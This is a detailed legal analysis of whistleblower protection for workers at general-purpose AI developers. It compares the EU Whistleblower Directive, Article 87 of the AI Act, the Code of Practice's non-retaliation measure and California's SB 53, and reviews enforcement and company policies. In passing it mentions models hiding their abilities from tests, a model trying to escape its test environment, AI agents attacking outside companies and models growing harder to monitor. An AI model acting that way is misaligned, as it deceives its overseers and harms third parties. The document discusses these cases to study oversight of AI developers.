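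The consolidated Directive of 30 December 2024 does not list the AI Act among the laws that have amended it, so Article 87 of the Act has to extend the Directive on its own. In a country whose whistleblower law copies the Directive's original list of EU acts, an employer could argue that the national law does not mention the AI Act. The worker has a good reply, because the AI Act is a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and national courts must interpret national law in line with EU law as far as they can. She should still take legal advice on this before she reports.

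The AI Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. Chapter V, on general-purpose models, and a few other parts began to apply a year earlier. Article 87, in Chapter IX, is not one of those parts, so it applies from 2 August 2026.

The EU amended the Act just before that date through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the law was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. The Omnibus postponed the main rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but the final text from the Council of the EU (2026) confirms 2 August 2026 as the general date of application. That text lists no amendments to the articles between 77 and 95, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks every addition and deletion,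 shows no change to Article 87. The Directive has therefore covered reports of AI Act infringements since 2 August 2026.

The Omnibus makes reporting simpler for some workers. With a few exceptions, the AI Office now has exclusive competence over AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. An engineer with concerns about both a chatbot and the model behind it will usually need to contact only one authority.

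### The year before Article 87 applied

Between August 2025 and August 2026, the Directive did not automatically protect an employee who reported a company for infringing the duties on general-purpose models. The European Commission stated on its AI Act Service Desk that most providers of the most advanced models had signed the Code and were implementing it.

For almost the first four months, workers did not have the AI Office's whistleblower tool either. Once it opened, their main safeguard was confidentiality, according to eucrim. Confidentiality protects a whistleblower only as long as her employer cannot work out who she is. If four people have seen a test result and the AI Office asks the company about it, the company can narrow the source down to those four.

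The Directive already protected whistleblowers in certain cases involving product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security. For example, an engineer who reported that his company had trained a model on unlawfully obtained medical records would have been covered, because he was also reporting a data protection breach. If an evaluator reported that the company had skipped its tests for cyberattack capabilities, the report would probably have fallen outside these areas.

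The Commission's position was that protection did not start automatically until August 2026. A lawyer could have argued that the Directive already covered breaches of the AI Act, because Article 2(1)(c) covers breaches relating to the EU's internal market and one purpose of the Act is to improve that market. But that reading would have made Article 87 largely unnecessary.

National law could also fill the gap, because Articles 2(2) and 25 of the Directive let member states give more protection than it requires. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act 2014, for example, protects workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if it involves no breach of EU law.

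Indicator 7 was the only text that specifically addressed retaliation against other workers at signatories for reporting systemic risk. These workers had to trust their employer to follow it, since the Commission could not yet enforce the duties that the Code supports.

Article 87 has no transitional rule for reports made before it began to apply. Suppose an engineer reported an infringement in May 2026 and her company dismissed her for it in September. Under Article 6(1) of the Directive, she needed reasonable grounds, when she reported, to believe that her information fell within the Directive's scope, and in May it probably did not. She could reply that the retaliation happened after Article 87 began to apply, and that the article exists to prevent such retaliation. The outcome is uncertain. Someone in her position who still has a job could reduce the risk by sending the AI Office an updated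 report now.

The Directive covers new reports of past breaches, so a worker can now report that her company concealed test results in autumn 2025.

### The two texts compared

The table compares the Directive's main articles with Measure 8.3, mostly indicator 7. The Directive sets minimum standards, so the national law a worker relies on may protect her further.

| Point | Whistleblower Directive | Measure 8.3 |
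|---|---|---|
| Persons covered | Current, former and prospective workers, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and contractors' staff; also helpers, colleagues, relatives and connected companies (Article 4) | "Any person" with information from work for the signatory |
| Subject matter | Breaches of EU rules within its scope, including very likely breaches and attempts to conceal them (Articles 2 and 5) | Systemic risks from the signatory's models, with or without a breach |
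| Belief required | Reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and within the Directive's scope (Article 6) | Reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true |
| Recipients | The organisation, national authorities and EU bodies (Articles 6, 7 and 10) | "Competent authorities" |
| Public disclosure | Protected if earlier reports led to no appropriate action in time, or if the reporter reasonably fears imminent danger, retaliation by reporting externally, or an ineffective response (Article 15) | Uncertain, because of the word "publishing" |
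| Forbidden acts | Any form of retaliation, including threats and attempts, with fifteen groups of examples (Article 19) | Retaliation in any form, with five examples |
| Burden of proof | The employer must justify its action once the worker shows a report and a detriment (Article 21) | No rule |
| Remedies | Interim relief and full compensation under national law, with access to advice and legal aid (Articles 20 and 21) | None |
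| Penalties | National penalties for retaliation, hindering reports, vexatious lawsuits and revealing a reporter's identity (Article 23) | None |
| Waiver by contract | No agreement or policy can waive or limit the rights (Article 24) | No rule |

The Code's wording is broader than the Directive's on what a report can be about and on what belief qualifies a reporter for protection. The Directive is broader or clearer on almost everything else, and only the Directive leads to a claim in court.

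### Rights that a worker can enforce

The shift in the burden of proof is probably the Directive's most valuable protection. Suppose an engineer reports an infringement in March, and in October the company includes her in a round of layoffs. Without a special rule, she might have to prove why the company chose her, even though the company holds the emails that explain its choice. Under Article 21(5), the company has to justify its choice instead, for example by showing that it wrote its selection criteria before her report and applied them consistently to everyone.

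Article 21 of the Directive also protects whistleblowers against lawsuits. A worker who reports is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or disclosing trade secrets if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. She could therefore send the AI Office the test logs that show the breach, but if she also sent the company's entire codebase, she could be liable for disclosing the parts unrelated to it. Under Article 21(3), she is not liable for how she obtained the evidence either, unless obtaining it was itself a crime, as hacking into a colleague's account would be.

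The rule against waiver matters because departing employees often sign away the right to criticise their employer. The Future of Life Institute describes the case of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook director. According to Louise Haigh, a British MP, Wynn-Williams faced a fine of $50,000 for each breach of an order that stopped her from disparaging Meta. Meta replied that she had signed the non-disparagement agreement voluntarily. Where the Directive applies, workers cannot waive its protection, even voluntarily. However, it protects a disclosure about a former employer only if the disclosure concerns a breach, and a public disclosure must also meet the conditions in Article 15.

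The Directive also has a rule for workers who report to the wrong authority, which Indicator 7 lacks. Under Article 11(6), a national authority that receives a report outside its competence must pass it securely to the right one and tell the worker that it has done so.

Article 3 of the Directive leaves rules on classified information, legal professional privilege and national security untouched, which could affect AI evaluators in particular. If a company tests a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons with a government agency, some of the results may be classified, and an evaluator who sends those to the AI Office could still be breaking secrecy law. Indicator 7 has no such exception, but a voluntary code cannot override secrecy law.

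A worker who knowingly reports false information can also face penalties, under Article 23(2). An honest mistake does not count.

### Serious risks that break no rule

The Directive covers reports of breaches, whereas indicator 7 covers reports of systemic risk. These often overlap, because a company that finds a serious danger and does nothing about it is probably infringing Article 55(1) of the AI Act.

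However, a provider can comply fully with the Act without removing the danger. Suppose an engineer invents a new way of questioning a model and discovers that the model can hide its abilities from the company's tests. The company had used the best available methods, and it starts investigating as soon as she tells it. She thinks the AI Office should know immediately. At that point she has found a serious systemic risk but may have no infringement to report, unless the discovery already amounts to a serious incident.

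Disagreements about acceptable risk can have the same result. Under Commitment 4, signatories set their own criteria for deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable. An evaluator may reasonably worry that her company tolerates too much risk, and other experts may agree, but if the company's criteria are defensible, there may be no breach for her to report. The same may be true if the company departs from its own Framework, since doing so does not always infringe the Act.

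The Directive's wording narrows this gap in three ways. It covers acts that comply with the letter of a rule but defeat its purpose, and breaches that have not happened but are very likely to. The reporter also does not have to be right about the law, since Article 6(1) requires only reasonable grounds to believe that her information was within the Directive's scope. An engineer who carefully compares her company's conduct with Article 55(1) and reaches the wrong conclusion can still qualify for protection.

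An engineer who tells the AI Office that her company has followed the rules but its model is dangerous is in a weaker position, because her own account places her report outside the Directive. Indicator 7 covers her because it does not require her to identify a broken rule. This is the Code's clearest addition to the law, and it matters for AI because researchers may discover a danger before legislators have written a rule about it.

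The yearly notice in indicator 6 is a smaller addition, since the Directive does not require employers to repeat their information about external reporting every year. As worded, the Code also applies beyond the EU. Indicator 7 covers "any person" who worked for the signatory, with no condition on where that person lives or works. A company could argue that a code under an EU law is meant for people in the EU. However, many of the best-known signatories develop their models largely in the United States, so limiting the indicator to EU staff would exclude many of the people most likely to notice a systemic risk.

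### Engineers in Dublin and San Francisco

Suppose a signatory has two engineers, one in Dublin and one in San Francisco, testing the same new model. In 9 of 30 attempts, the model completes a simulated attack on a hospital network. Managers leave these results out of the company's Model Report to the AI Office and include only those from an earlier version, which failed every time. In September 2026, both engineers report the omission to the AI Office through its whistleblower tool. The company works out who they are and dismisses them.

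The Dublin engineer first has to connect her report to a breach. The Model Report is a document under the Code, so an omission from it does not automatically infringe the AI Act. But the company will struggle to defend a risk assessment under Article 55(1) that leaves out nine successful attacks. Her case is stronger if the AI Office had formally requested the results, because the company can be fined for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Article 91 of the Act requires the request to mention these fines.

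The AI Office is also a suitable recipient for a whistleblower's report, because Article 6(4) of the Directive gives people who report to EU bodies the same protection as those who report to national authorities. This provision is needed because the Directive defines a "competent authority" as a national authority, and the AI Office belongs to the Commission.

Her claim against the company relies on the Irish law that implements the Directive, so the company has to justify the dismissal. If she reported anonymously and the company later identified her, she still has this protection, but she may need to prove that the report was hers. The tool's confirmation of receipt would be useful evidence. She can ask for interim relief while the case continues, and for full compensation if she wins.

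Indicator 7 also covers her, but adds little protection. It would matter more if she could not show reasonable grounds for believing there was a breach, because the nine attacks would still be evidence of a systemic risk. Even then, she could not sue the company for departing from an indicator.

The wording of indicator 7 covers the San Francisco engineer in the same way. The Directive probably does not protect her, since she works in California for an American employer. It could if she had a contract with the Irish subsidiary or was only temporarily in California.

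Her most relevant statute is SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Its whistleblower rules cover reports of violations of the statute and of specific, substantial dangers to public health or safety, as the Future of Life Institute notes. The danger must result from a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

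SB 53 protects "covered employees" from retaliation, meaning employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who tests models for dangerous capabilities probably qualifies. A salesperson who came across the test results would not, and neither would a self-employed tester, although both could fall within indicator 7.

The San Francisco engineer's main problem is that she reported only to the AI Office, which is not a recipient covered by SB 53. The law protects disclosures to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the reported issue. If the company dismissed her only because of her report to the AI Office, SB 53 may give her no claim. She would have been much safer if she had sent the same evidence to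 the Attorney General or raised it with her manager first.

She would also have to show that the omission falls within SB 53's subject matter. Nine simulated attacks on a hospital network could be evidence of a catastrophic risk, but only if she had reasonable cause to believe that a real attack could cause harm on the scale SB 53 requires. Alternatively, she could rely on SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The company might reply that it had made the statement to a European regulator, or that it had acted reasonably and in good faith. The claim of good faith would be hard to sustain if managers deliberately removed the results.

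If she met these conditions, her rights would be similar to the Dublin engineer's, except that she would first have to show that her protected disclosure contributed to the dismissal, which the Directive presumes. The company would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court could also award her attorney's fees. These rights depend on a state law, which Congress could override.

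| Question | Dublin engineer | San Francisco engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Does indicator 7 cover her report to the AI Office? | Yes | Yes |
| Does a statute protect that report? | Yes, through the Irish law that implements the Directive | Probably not under SB 53, because of the recipient |
| Does a statute protect a report to her manager? | Yes, if she reasonably believes it concerns a breach | Yes, if she is a covered employee and the subject qualifies |
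| Who has to prove the reason for the dismissal? | The company, once she shows the report and the dismissal | She must first show that a protected disclosure contributed to it |

The two engineers found the same problem and used the same tool. The Code treats them equally, but only the one in Dublin can be reasonably confident of a legal remedy.

### Help or false assurance

The case for adding a voluntary code to a statute is strongest where the statute does not apply. Indicator 7 covers an engineer in San Francisco, a tester who finds a danger that breaks no rule, and anyone who reported in the year before Article 87 applied. A company can change its policy in a week, while legislators can take years to close such gaps. A manager who knows that the policy forbids retaliation may hesitate before punishing someone, even if no court would intervene.

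The Code also gives outsiders a standard to compare companies against, as the Future of Life Institute does with indicator 6. A company that has signed it will find it harder to dismiss such a comparison as one organisation's opinion of good practice.

The opposite view is that the Code could encourage people to take risks that it cannot protect them from. Suppose the San Francisco engineer receives a yearly email saying that her company does not retaliate against people who report systemic risks to the authorities. She may reasonably assume this protects her and contact the AI Office without consulting a lawyer. The email would then leave her worse off than no email, because a lawyer would have told her to write to the Attorney General as well.

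The same confusion can harm workers in the EU. A worker who reads only the word "publishing" in indicator 7 might go to a newspaper without meeting the Directive's conditions for public disclosure. A voluntary text may also reduce the pressure on legislators to improve the law, since companies can say they have already dealt with the problem.

Recital 41 of the Omnibus, in the Council of the EU's text, describes the codes of practice under Article 56 as having "limited legal effect". This supports the warning about false assurance, but the Code can still be useful to workers. Most of them will never go to court. They need their employer not to retaliate, and a clear policy can help with that.

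The Code is more likely to help staff than to mislead them if the company explains the Code's limits. For staff in California, the yearly notice should explain who counts as a covered employee under SB 53 and that the AI Office is not among the recipients the law lists for protected disclosures. A company that sends everyone the same reassuring paragraph may satisfy indicator 6 and still mislead its American staff about their legal protection.

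A change in the law would protect workers better than a clearer notice. Article 27 of the Directive required the Commission to report by 17 December 2025 on how the Directive had worked, and to consider whether to extend it to more EU laws or areas. But extending it in this way would not help someone who reports a serious risk when no rule has been broken. To protect that person, legislators would have to cover people who report serious dangers as well as those who report breaches, as Ireland already does for dangers to health and safety.

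## Who can enforce the commitments

The AI Office can investigate a signatory that retaliates against a worker, but the Commission can fine the signatory only if the retaliation is connected to an infringement of the AI Act. The worker can go to court, but must base the claim on a legal duty outside the Code.

### From a dismissal to a fine

If a signatory dismissed an evaluator for telling the AI Office that the company's report understates a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, the AI Office would probably start by talking to the company. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues as a "first tool of choice", with formal powers kept for cases where dialogue is not sufficient.

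The next step is a formal request for information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may ask for the documentation a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and for any additional information it needs to assess compliance with the Act. It must state the purpose of the request and set a deadline. If it asked for managers' emails about a dismissal, it would have to explain why it needs them, since their relevance to AI regulation is not obvious. A good reason would be that the company may have removed the person who was correcting its risk assessment.

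The AI Office can also ask for the records that signatories keep under Measure 10.1, though these are better evidence about the model than about the dismissal. Signatories keep detailed documentation of their model evaluations for at least ten years after the model's release, so the AI Office can check whether the evaluator was right about the cyberattacks. Risk culture falls only under the looser provision on processes, measures and key decisions, and the Code's Safety and Security chapter lets signatories wait to compile this information until the AI Office requests it. A yearly notice or a staff survey fits that provision, but the company would deny that a dismissal does, and Measure 10.1 does not mention complaints of retaliation.

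If the AI Office concludes that the company has not adhered to Measure 8.3, the company can no longer use its signature to show that it handles risk culture properly and would have to show compliance by other means. The European Commission's *General FAQ* applies this principle to whole chapters: a provider that opts out of one loses the Code's benefits "in that respect". Extending it to a single measure is a reasonable inference, but Articles 91, 93 and 101 contain no separate procedure for such a finding. Providers outside the Code can expect more requests for information and for access to their models, and the AI Office might treat a signatory it no longer trusted similarly.

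Article 93 lets the Commission request measures, but it fits retaliation badly. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds:

- measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which do not include the duties on systemic risk in Article 55;
- mitigation measures, if an evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level;
- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

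A request to protect people who report risks would have to come under the second kind, which depends on an evaluation. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the evaluation involves access to the model through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. This could confirm that the model is dangerous, but it would not reveal that staff are afraid. The Commission could then ask for stronger safeguards, but asking the company to reinstate the evaluator would require a very broad reading of Article 93.

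A voluntary offer from the company is more promising. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the company before requesting measures. The company could offer, for example, to have an independent director approve every dismissal from the risk team. If the offer counts as a mitigation measure for a systemic risk at EU level, the Commission can make it binding by decision and close the case. Non-retaliation would then be closer to a legal duty for that company, though this use of Article 93 is untested.

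The last step is a fine of up to 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million. The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists four grounds for a fine, each of which requires intent or negligence: infringing the Act, failing to answer a request properly, failing to comply with a measure under Article 93, and refusing access to a model for evaluation.

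Breaking a commitment in the Code is not one of the grounds for a fine. In its questions and answers on the Code, the European Commission states that the Code "does not impose obligations". To fine the company for the dismissal itself, the Commission would have to show that the dismissal infringed Article 55(1), for example by keeping the evaluator's results out of the risk assessment. The Commission could not rely on Article 87 instead, because it places no separate duty on providers.

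The Commission could punish a company more easily for a false answer about retaliation than for the retaliation itself. If the company replies to a formal request by saying it acted because of the evaluator's poor performance, but its own emails show that it acted because of her report, it has supplied incorrect information. The Commission could fine it for that without deciding whether Measure 8.3 rules out retaliation.

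When the Commission sets a fine, it must take account of commitments made in codes of practice, but Article 101 does not specify whether they raise or lower the amount. *EU Commission* (2025), a summary of the Commission's guidelines by the law firm Orrick, describes adherence as a possible mitigating factor. A company that had retaliated would find it harder to claim this mitigation. In early 2025, *The AI Act's GPAI Code* suggested that signatories might face additional penalties for violating their commitments. The Commission could also argue that a company acted knowingly if it retaliated after signing a text that lists non-retaliation. Both arguments for a higher fine are untested, and the company could challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

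### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission promised signatories lenient treatment during the first year. Its questions and answers stated that if signatories did not fully implement the Code immediately after signing, the AI Office would assume good faith and not reproach them for violating the Act. The *General FAQ* is more cautious, stating that the AI Office would "not necessarily" consider such companies to have broken their commitments. It gives the example of cybersecurity measures, which take time to build. A company does not need time to refrain from retaliation, so it could not easily have claimed this leniency if it retaliated.

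The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, which could delay action on a report about one of those models.

AI models that attacked outside companies during tests soon gave the Commission a reason to use its powers. OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed it on their incidents by the end of July, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. One set covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and the other covered copyright and summaries of training data.

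Mondaq states that more than 30 companies received the copyright set, while Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) gives that figure for both sets together, so it is unclear how many developers had to answer questions about safety. The Commission initially named no recipients, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them.

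On 6 November, the AI Office sent both companies further questions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told journalists that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened and which had occurred in Europe (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Commission also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

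None of the topics reported from August or November concerned whistleblowing, retaliation or risk culture. The closest was the question about changes in safety practices, which a company could answer by mentioning a better reporting channel.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* called the requests an investigation, but Virkkunen described investigations in November as a possible later step. The article also quotes a Commission official as saying that the AI Office will not apply the rules while a model is being tested, unless the model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. So if a company punished an engineer for reporting that a model had tried and failed to escape during testing, the Commission may see no infringement in the company's handling of the model and would then have little basis for a fine.

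Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected more corrective orders than major fines in the first year, as happened under earlier EU rules on data protection and cybersecurity.

### Why a worker cannot sue under the Code

The dismissed evaluator cannot ask a court to enforce indicator 7, because the Code is not legislation and she is not a party to it. Latham & Watkins points out that the AI Act does not create a dedicated claim for damages either.

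A worker's lawyer could argue that the company's signature is a contract for the benefit of its workers. The *General FAQ* asks for a signature from someone with authority to "bind the provider" to the Code, which sounds contractual. The argument is untested, and it is weak because the same FAQ allows signatories to withdraw at any time, the Commission denies that the Code imposes obligations, and the Code lists non-retaliation only as an example of an indicator.

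Latham & Watkins expects people harmed by infringements of the Act to rely on other laws, such as Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives a right to compensation for unlawful use of personal data. A worker could claim compensation under Article 82 if the company had unlawfully searched her private messages to find out who had contacted the AI Office. She would have to prove that the search caused her loss, and the claim would not cover retaliation in general.

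Where the Whistleblower Directive applies, it is the better route. Indirect routes matter more to workers whom no whistleblower statute protects.

### Contracts, promises and public statements

A company's own whistleblower protection policy is the most promising of these routes. If the employment contract incorporates a policy against dismissing anyone for reporting a systemic risk to the authorities, such a dismissal breaches the contract. Many policies are less clear. Under Irish law, a court would ask whether the wording is definite enough to be a contract term and whether the company meant it to be one. A statement that the policy "does not form part of your contract" would count heavily against the worker. Californian courts can also infer contract terms from company policies, but many American contracts state that either side may end the employment at any time.

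Some countries also bind employers to promises that staff never formally accepted. In Germany, an employer's promise to its whole workforce (a *Gesamtzusage*) can become part of each employee's contract, and the employer usually cannot withdraw it on its own. French courts enforce an employer's unilateral undertaking to its staff until the employer ends it properly, which includes informing employees and their representatives and giving reasonable notice. Judges developed both doctrines mainly for benefits such as bonuses and pensions, and neither has been tested on a non-retaliation promise made under the Code.

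These doctrines make the yearly notice in indicator 6 important. A company sends its signature to the AI Office, so the signature is hardly a promise to staff. An email telling all employees that the company will not retaliate against them is much closer to one. The email would not help a self-employed tester, because the doctrines concern employees. An employee who sues for breach of contract generally has to prove why the company dismissed her, because the Directive's shift in the burden of proof does not apply.

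The third route concerns misleading statements. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* mentions that EU law on unfair commercial practices provides a regulatory backstop for self-regulation. Under Directive 2005/29/EC, a company can mislead consumers by breaking a code of conduct it publicly claims to follow. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, and the breach must be likely to affect consumers' decisions. Non-retaliation appears in the Code as an example of an indicator, which is hardly a firm commitment, and few people choose a chatbot based on how its developer treats whistleblowers. A company's claim on its website that it never retaliates would be easier to challenge, because it is a statement of fact that evidence can disprove.

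Even a successful case would not compensate the worker, because the directive protects people as consumers, not as employees. Consumer authorities or competitors would probably bring the case. Investors in a listed company might have a claim under securities law, but they would have to show that the statement mattered to them as investors. Neither approach has been tested against a signatory.

### How the AI Office would find out

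The AI Office will usually learn of retaliation, if at all, from the person who suffered it. The company has little reason to volunteer the information, and a dismissal is not one of the serious incidents it commits to report under Commitment 9. Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had sometimes learned even of serious incidents from the press. Retaliation is easier to hide than those incidents, especially if the worker has signed a settlement and wants another job in the industry.

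Anonymity makes the non-retaliation commitment even harder to enforce. A worker who used the AI Office's whistleblower tool without giving her name cannot easily complain about her dismissal without revealing who she is. The AI Office would have to ask the company about the dismissal to establish what happened, but asking would confirm the company's suspicion that she was the source.

A whistleblower who waits for the AI Office to act risks missing the deadline to challenge her dismissal in court. In Germany, that deadline is three weeks after she receives written notice, while the AI Office allows itself three months or more to report the results of an investigation. The AI Office also cannot award her compensation.

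The AI Office could rely less on victims coming forward if it asked all signatories the same questions, such as how many people had left their risk teams in the past year and how many of them had first raised a concern under their own names. No single whistleblower would have prompted the request. If, for example, 10 of a company's 40 evaluators had raised concerns, and 4 of those 10 had left compared with 3 of the other 30, the departure rates would be 40% and 10%. That difference would justify closer questions, but it would not prove retaliation, because people who disagree with their employer are also more likely to resign.

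Colleagues can report too, and so can contractors who saw what happened. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, can also ask the Commission under Article 91(3) to request information that the panel needs for its own tasks. The panel would have to substantiate its request, so someone would still need to bring it evidence.

### Flexible supervision or a binding rule

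There is a good case for leaving most of risk culture to dialogue. The AI Office can discuss problems that no rule would describe well, such as an overworked risk team. Managers may be more candid if admitting a weakness does not immediately lead to a fine. The AI Office's taskforce with signatories could also compare what works at different companies.

*The AI Act's GPAI Code* also argues that if the AI Office enforced voluntary commitments as strictly as legal duties, companies would have less reason to promise more than the law requires. The paper therefore suggests a "clear firewall" between the two, or a safe harbour for companies that make good-faith efforts. A signatory that dislikes strict supervision can also withdraw from the Code.

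One argument for a binding rule is that in a dialogue with the AI Office, managers describe the company's culture and the employee they punished is absent. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other organisations complained that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and called for the EU to build the capacity to verify them. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, similarly objects that the Code lets providers define what is relevant to disclose. Neither was writing about whistleblowers, but the criticism applies especially to retaliation, because a company can describe it as an ordinary personnel decision.

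Commercial pressure is another reason to have a rule. Virkkunen has warned that companies facing fierce competition might release products without enough testing. A company in that position has a strong motive to silence an evaluator who wants more tests, and the prospect of a friendly conversation with the AI Office months later may not deter it.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because non-retaliation differs from the other indicators. Tone from the top and comfort in raising concerns are matters of degree, and companies can reasonably approach them in different ways. Dismissing someone for giving the authorities honest information about a systemic risk is a specific act that a court can assess. The incentive argument is also weak here, since banning such dismissals would not discourage a company from running better surveys or training. It would be better to leave indicators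 1 to 5 to supervision and make non-retaliation binding.

A revised Code could partly address this by restoring the separate commitment from the March 2025 draft. The AI Office is to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by mid-2027, but companies could decline to sign the new version.

The Commission can also give a code "general validity", a term the Act does not define. One interpretation in *The AI Act's GPAI Code* is that this would make the Code enforceable against every provider, including companies such as Meta that refused to sign. Latham & Watkins thinks the Code has had general validity since its endorsement in August 2025, but still describes it as not legally binding. Even if the Code were enforceable against Meta, the company would have to promote a healthy risk culture, but non-retaliation would still be only an example of one.

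Only legislation could give every worker who reports a systemic risk a claim in court. A short law could ban retaliation for such reports, if made on reasonable grounds, and place the burden of proof on the employer.

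## What the signatories have published and done

Until legislators pass such a law, people who work for a signatory depend partly on what the company has promised them. OpenAI has published a full whistleblower policy, and Anthropic has published one for reports about its safety framework. Google, xAI and Mistral keep theirs private. OpenAI does not mention Measure 8.3 in its policy or in its public account of how it follows the Code. There is little evidence that the measure has changed any company's whistleblowing rules.

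The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most detailed comparison. It grades nine developers, including Meta and five signatories of the Safety and Security Chapter, on evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table combines the Institute's findings with OpenAI's own documents. "None reported" means that the Institute recorded nothing on the point. A company without a public policy may still have a good private one.

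| Company | Public policy | Safety risks that break no law | Contractors and former staff | Authorities | Retaliation and confidentiality agreements | Measure 8.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, dated 12 January 2026 | Covered | Contractors; former staff only under the EU appendix | Names US and Irish bodies, but not the AI Office | Bans retaliation; agreements do not restrict reports to regulators | Not mentioned |
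| Anthropic | In part, updated February 2026 | Covered, if they breach its safety framework; more broadly in its survey answers | Both, in its survey answers | Allows reports to authorities; none reported by name | Bans retaliation; no clauses that deter safety disclosures, in its survey answers | None reported |
| Google | No, only a Code of Conduct | Covered, judging by its scores | Covered, judging by its scores | Allows outside reports, judging by its scores | Bans retaliation; high score for exempting safety reports from agreements | None reported |
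| xAI | No | "Imminent threats to public safety" | Employees only, as of July 2025 | "Relevant government agencies" | Bans retaliation; none reported on agreements | None reported |
| Mistral | No, but it states that it has a policy | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Meta (not a signatory) | No, only a summary in its Code of Conduct | Covered, in its survey answers | Both, in its survey answers | None reported by name | Bans retaliation; scored 0 for exempting safety reports from agreements | None reported |

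The Institute does not grade Microsoft, Amazon or the smaller companies that also signed the Code, so their absence from the table is not a judgment of their policies. It names Microsoft, along with Volkswagen and Siemens, as an example of a large company that is open about its internal whistleblowing system. Such companies also publish yearly statistics on whistleblowing reports.

### OpenAI

In its Raising Concerns Policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguishes misconduct, such as fraud or breaking the law, from AI safety concerns. A safety concern is any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society, even if nobody has broken a rule. Examples include emerging risks from a model's new capabilities, gaps in testing, and departures from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rules on severe risks. This definition is broader in subject matter than indicator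 7 because the harm does not have to be large-scale.

OpenAI's policy allows workers to go to an outside authority at any time without telling the company first, and protects them from retaliation if they do so in good faith. This is close in substance to indicator 7, and OpenAI words it as a rule rather than an example.

How OpenAI handles an internal report depends heavily on how it classifies the report. For misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, appoints an investigator, and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the Compliance team consults experts and asks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. The team can pass the matter to senior leadership, to the Safety Advisory Group, which advises on deployments, or to a committee of the board. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation,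 and it sets no deadline for completing it.

Suppose an evaluator thinks that OpenAI's report to the AI Office understates a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. If she describes this as a concern about the model, no deadline applies, and she can expect to hear back when the review is over. The deadlines do apply if she describes it as a misleading statement to a regulator, because that is an allegation of misconduct, so she would do well to describe it as both.

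The policy's definition of retaliation is mostly generous and includes subtle treatment, such as deliberately isolating someone. But it excludes "honest feedback or performance management", whereas indicator 7 lists negative evaluations as a form of retaliation. A manager could punish the evaluator by putting her on a performance plan and rely on the exclusion. OpenAI would then have to decide whether the plan was genuine.

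OpenAI's policy covers contractors, interns and anyone else who provides services to the company. It covers former staff only under an appendix for the EU, which extends protection to everyone listed in Article 4 of the Whistleblower Directive. The appendix applies only in member states where OpenAI has at least 50 employees. Former employees from smaller European offices therefore have to rely on the law alone, which bans retaliation regardless of the employer's size.

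The policy's most surprising omission is the AI Office. It names several American agencies and directs staff to the California Attorney General's hotline for reports of potentially catastrophic safety issues. For the EU, it refers only to "competent national or EU authorities". A supplement for Ireland lists the Protected Disclosures Commissioner, the Data Protection Commission and the central bank, none of which supervises general-purpose AI models. The AI Office had opened its whistleblower tool seven weeks before the policy's date. The omission matters particularly in Dublin, because OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is the provider of its most advanced models in the EU.

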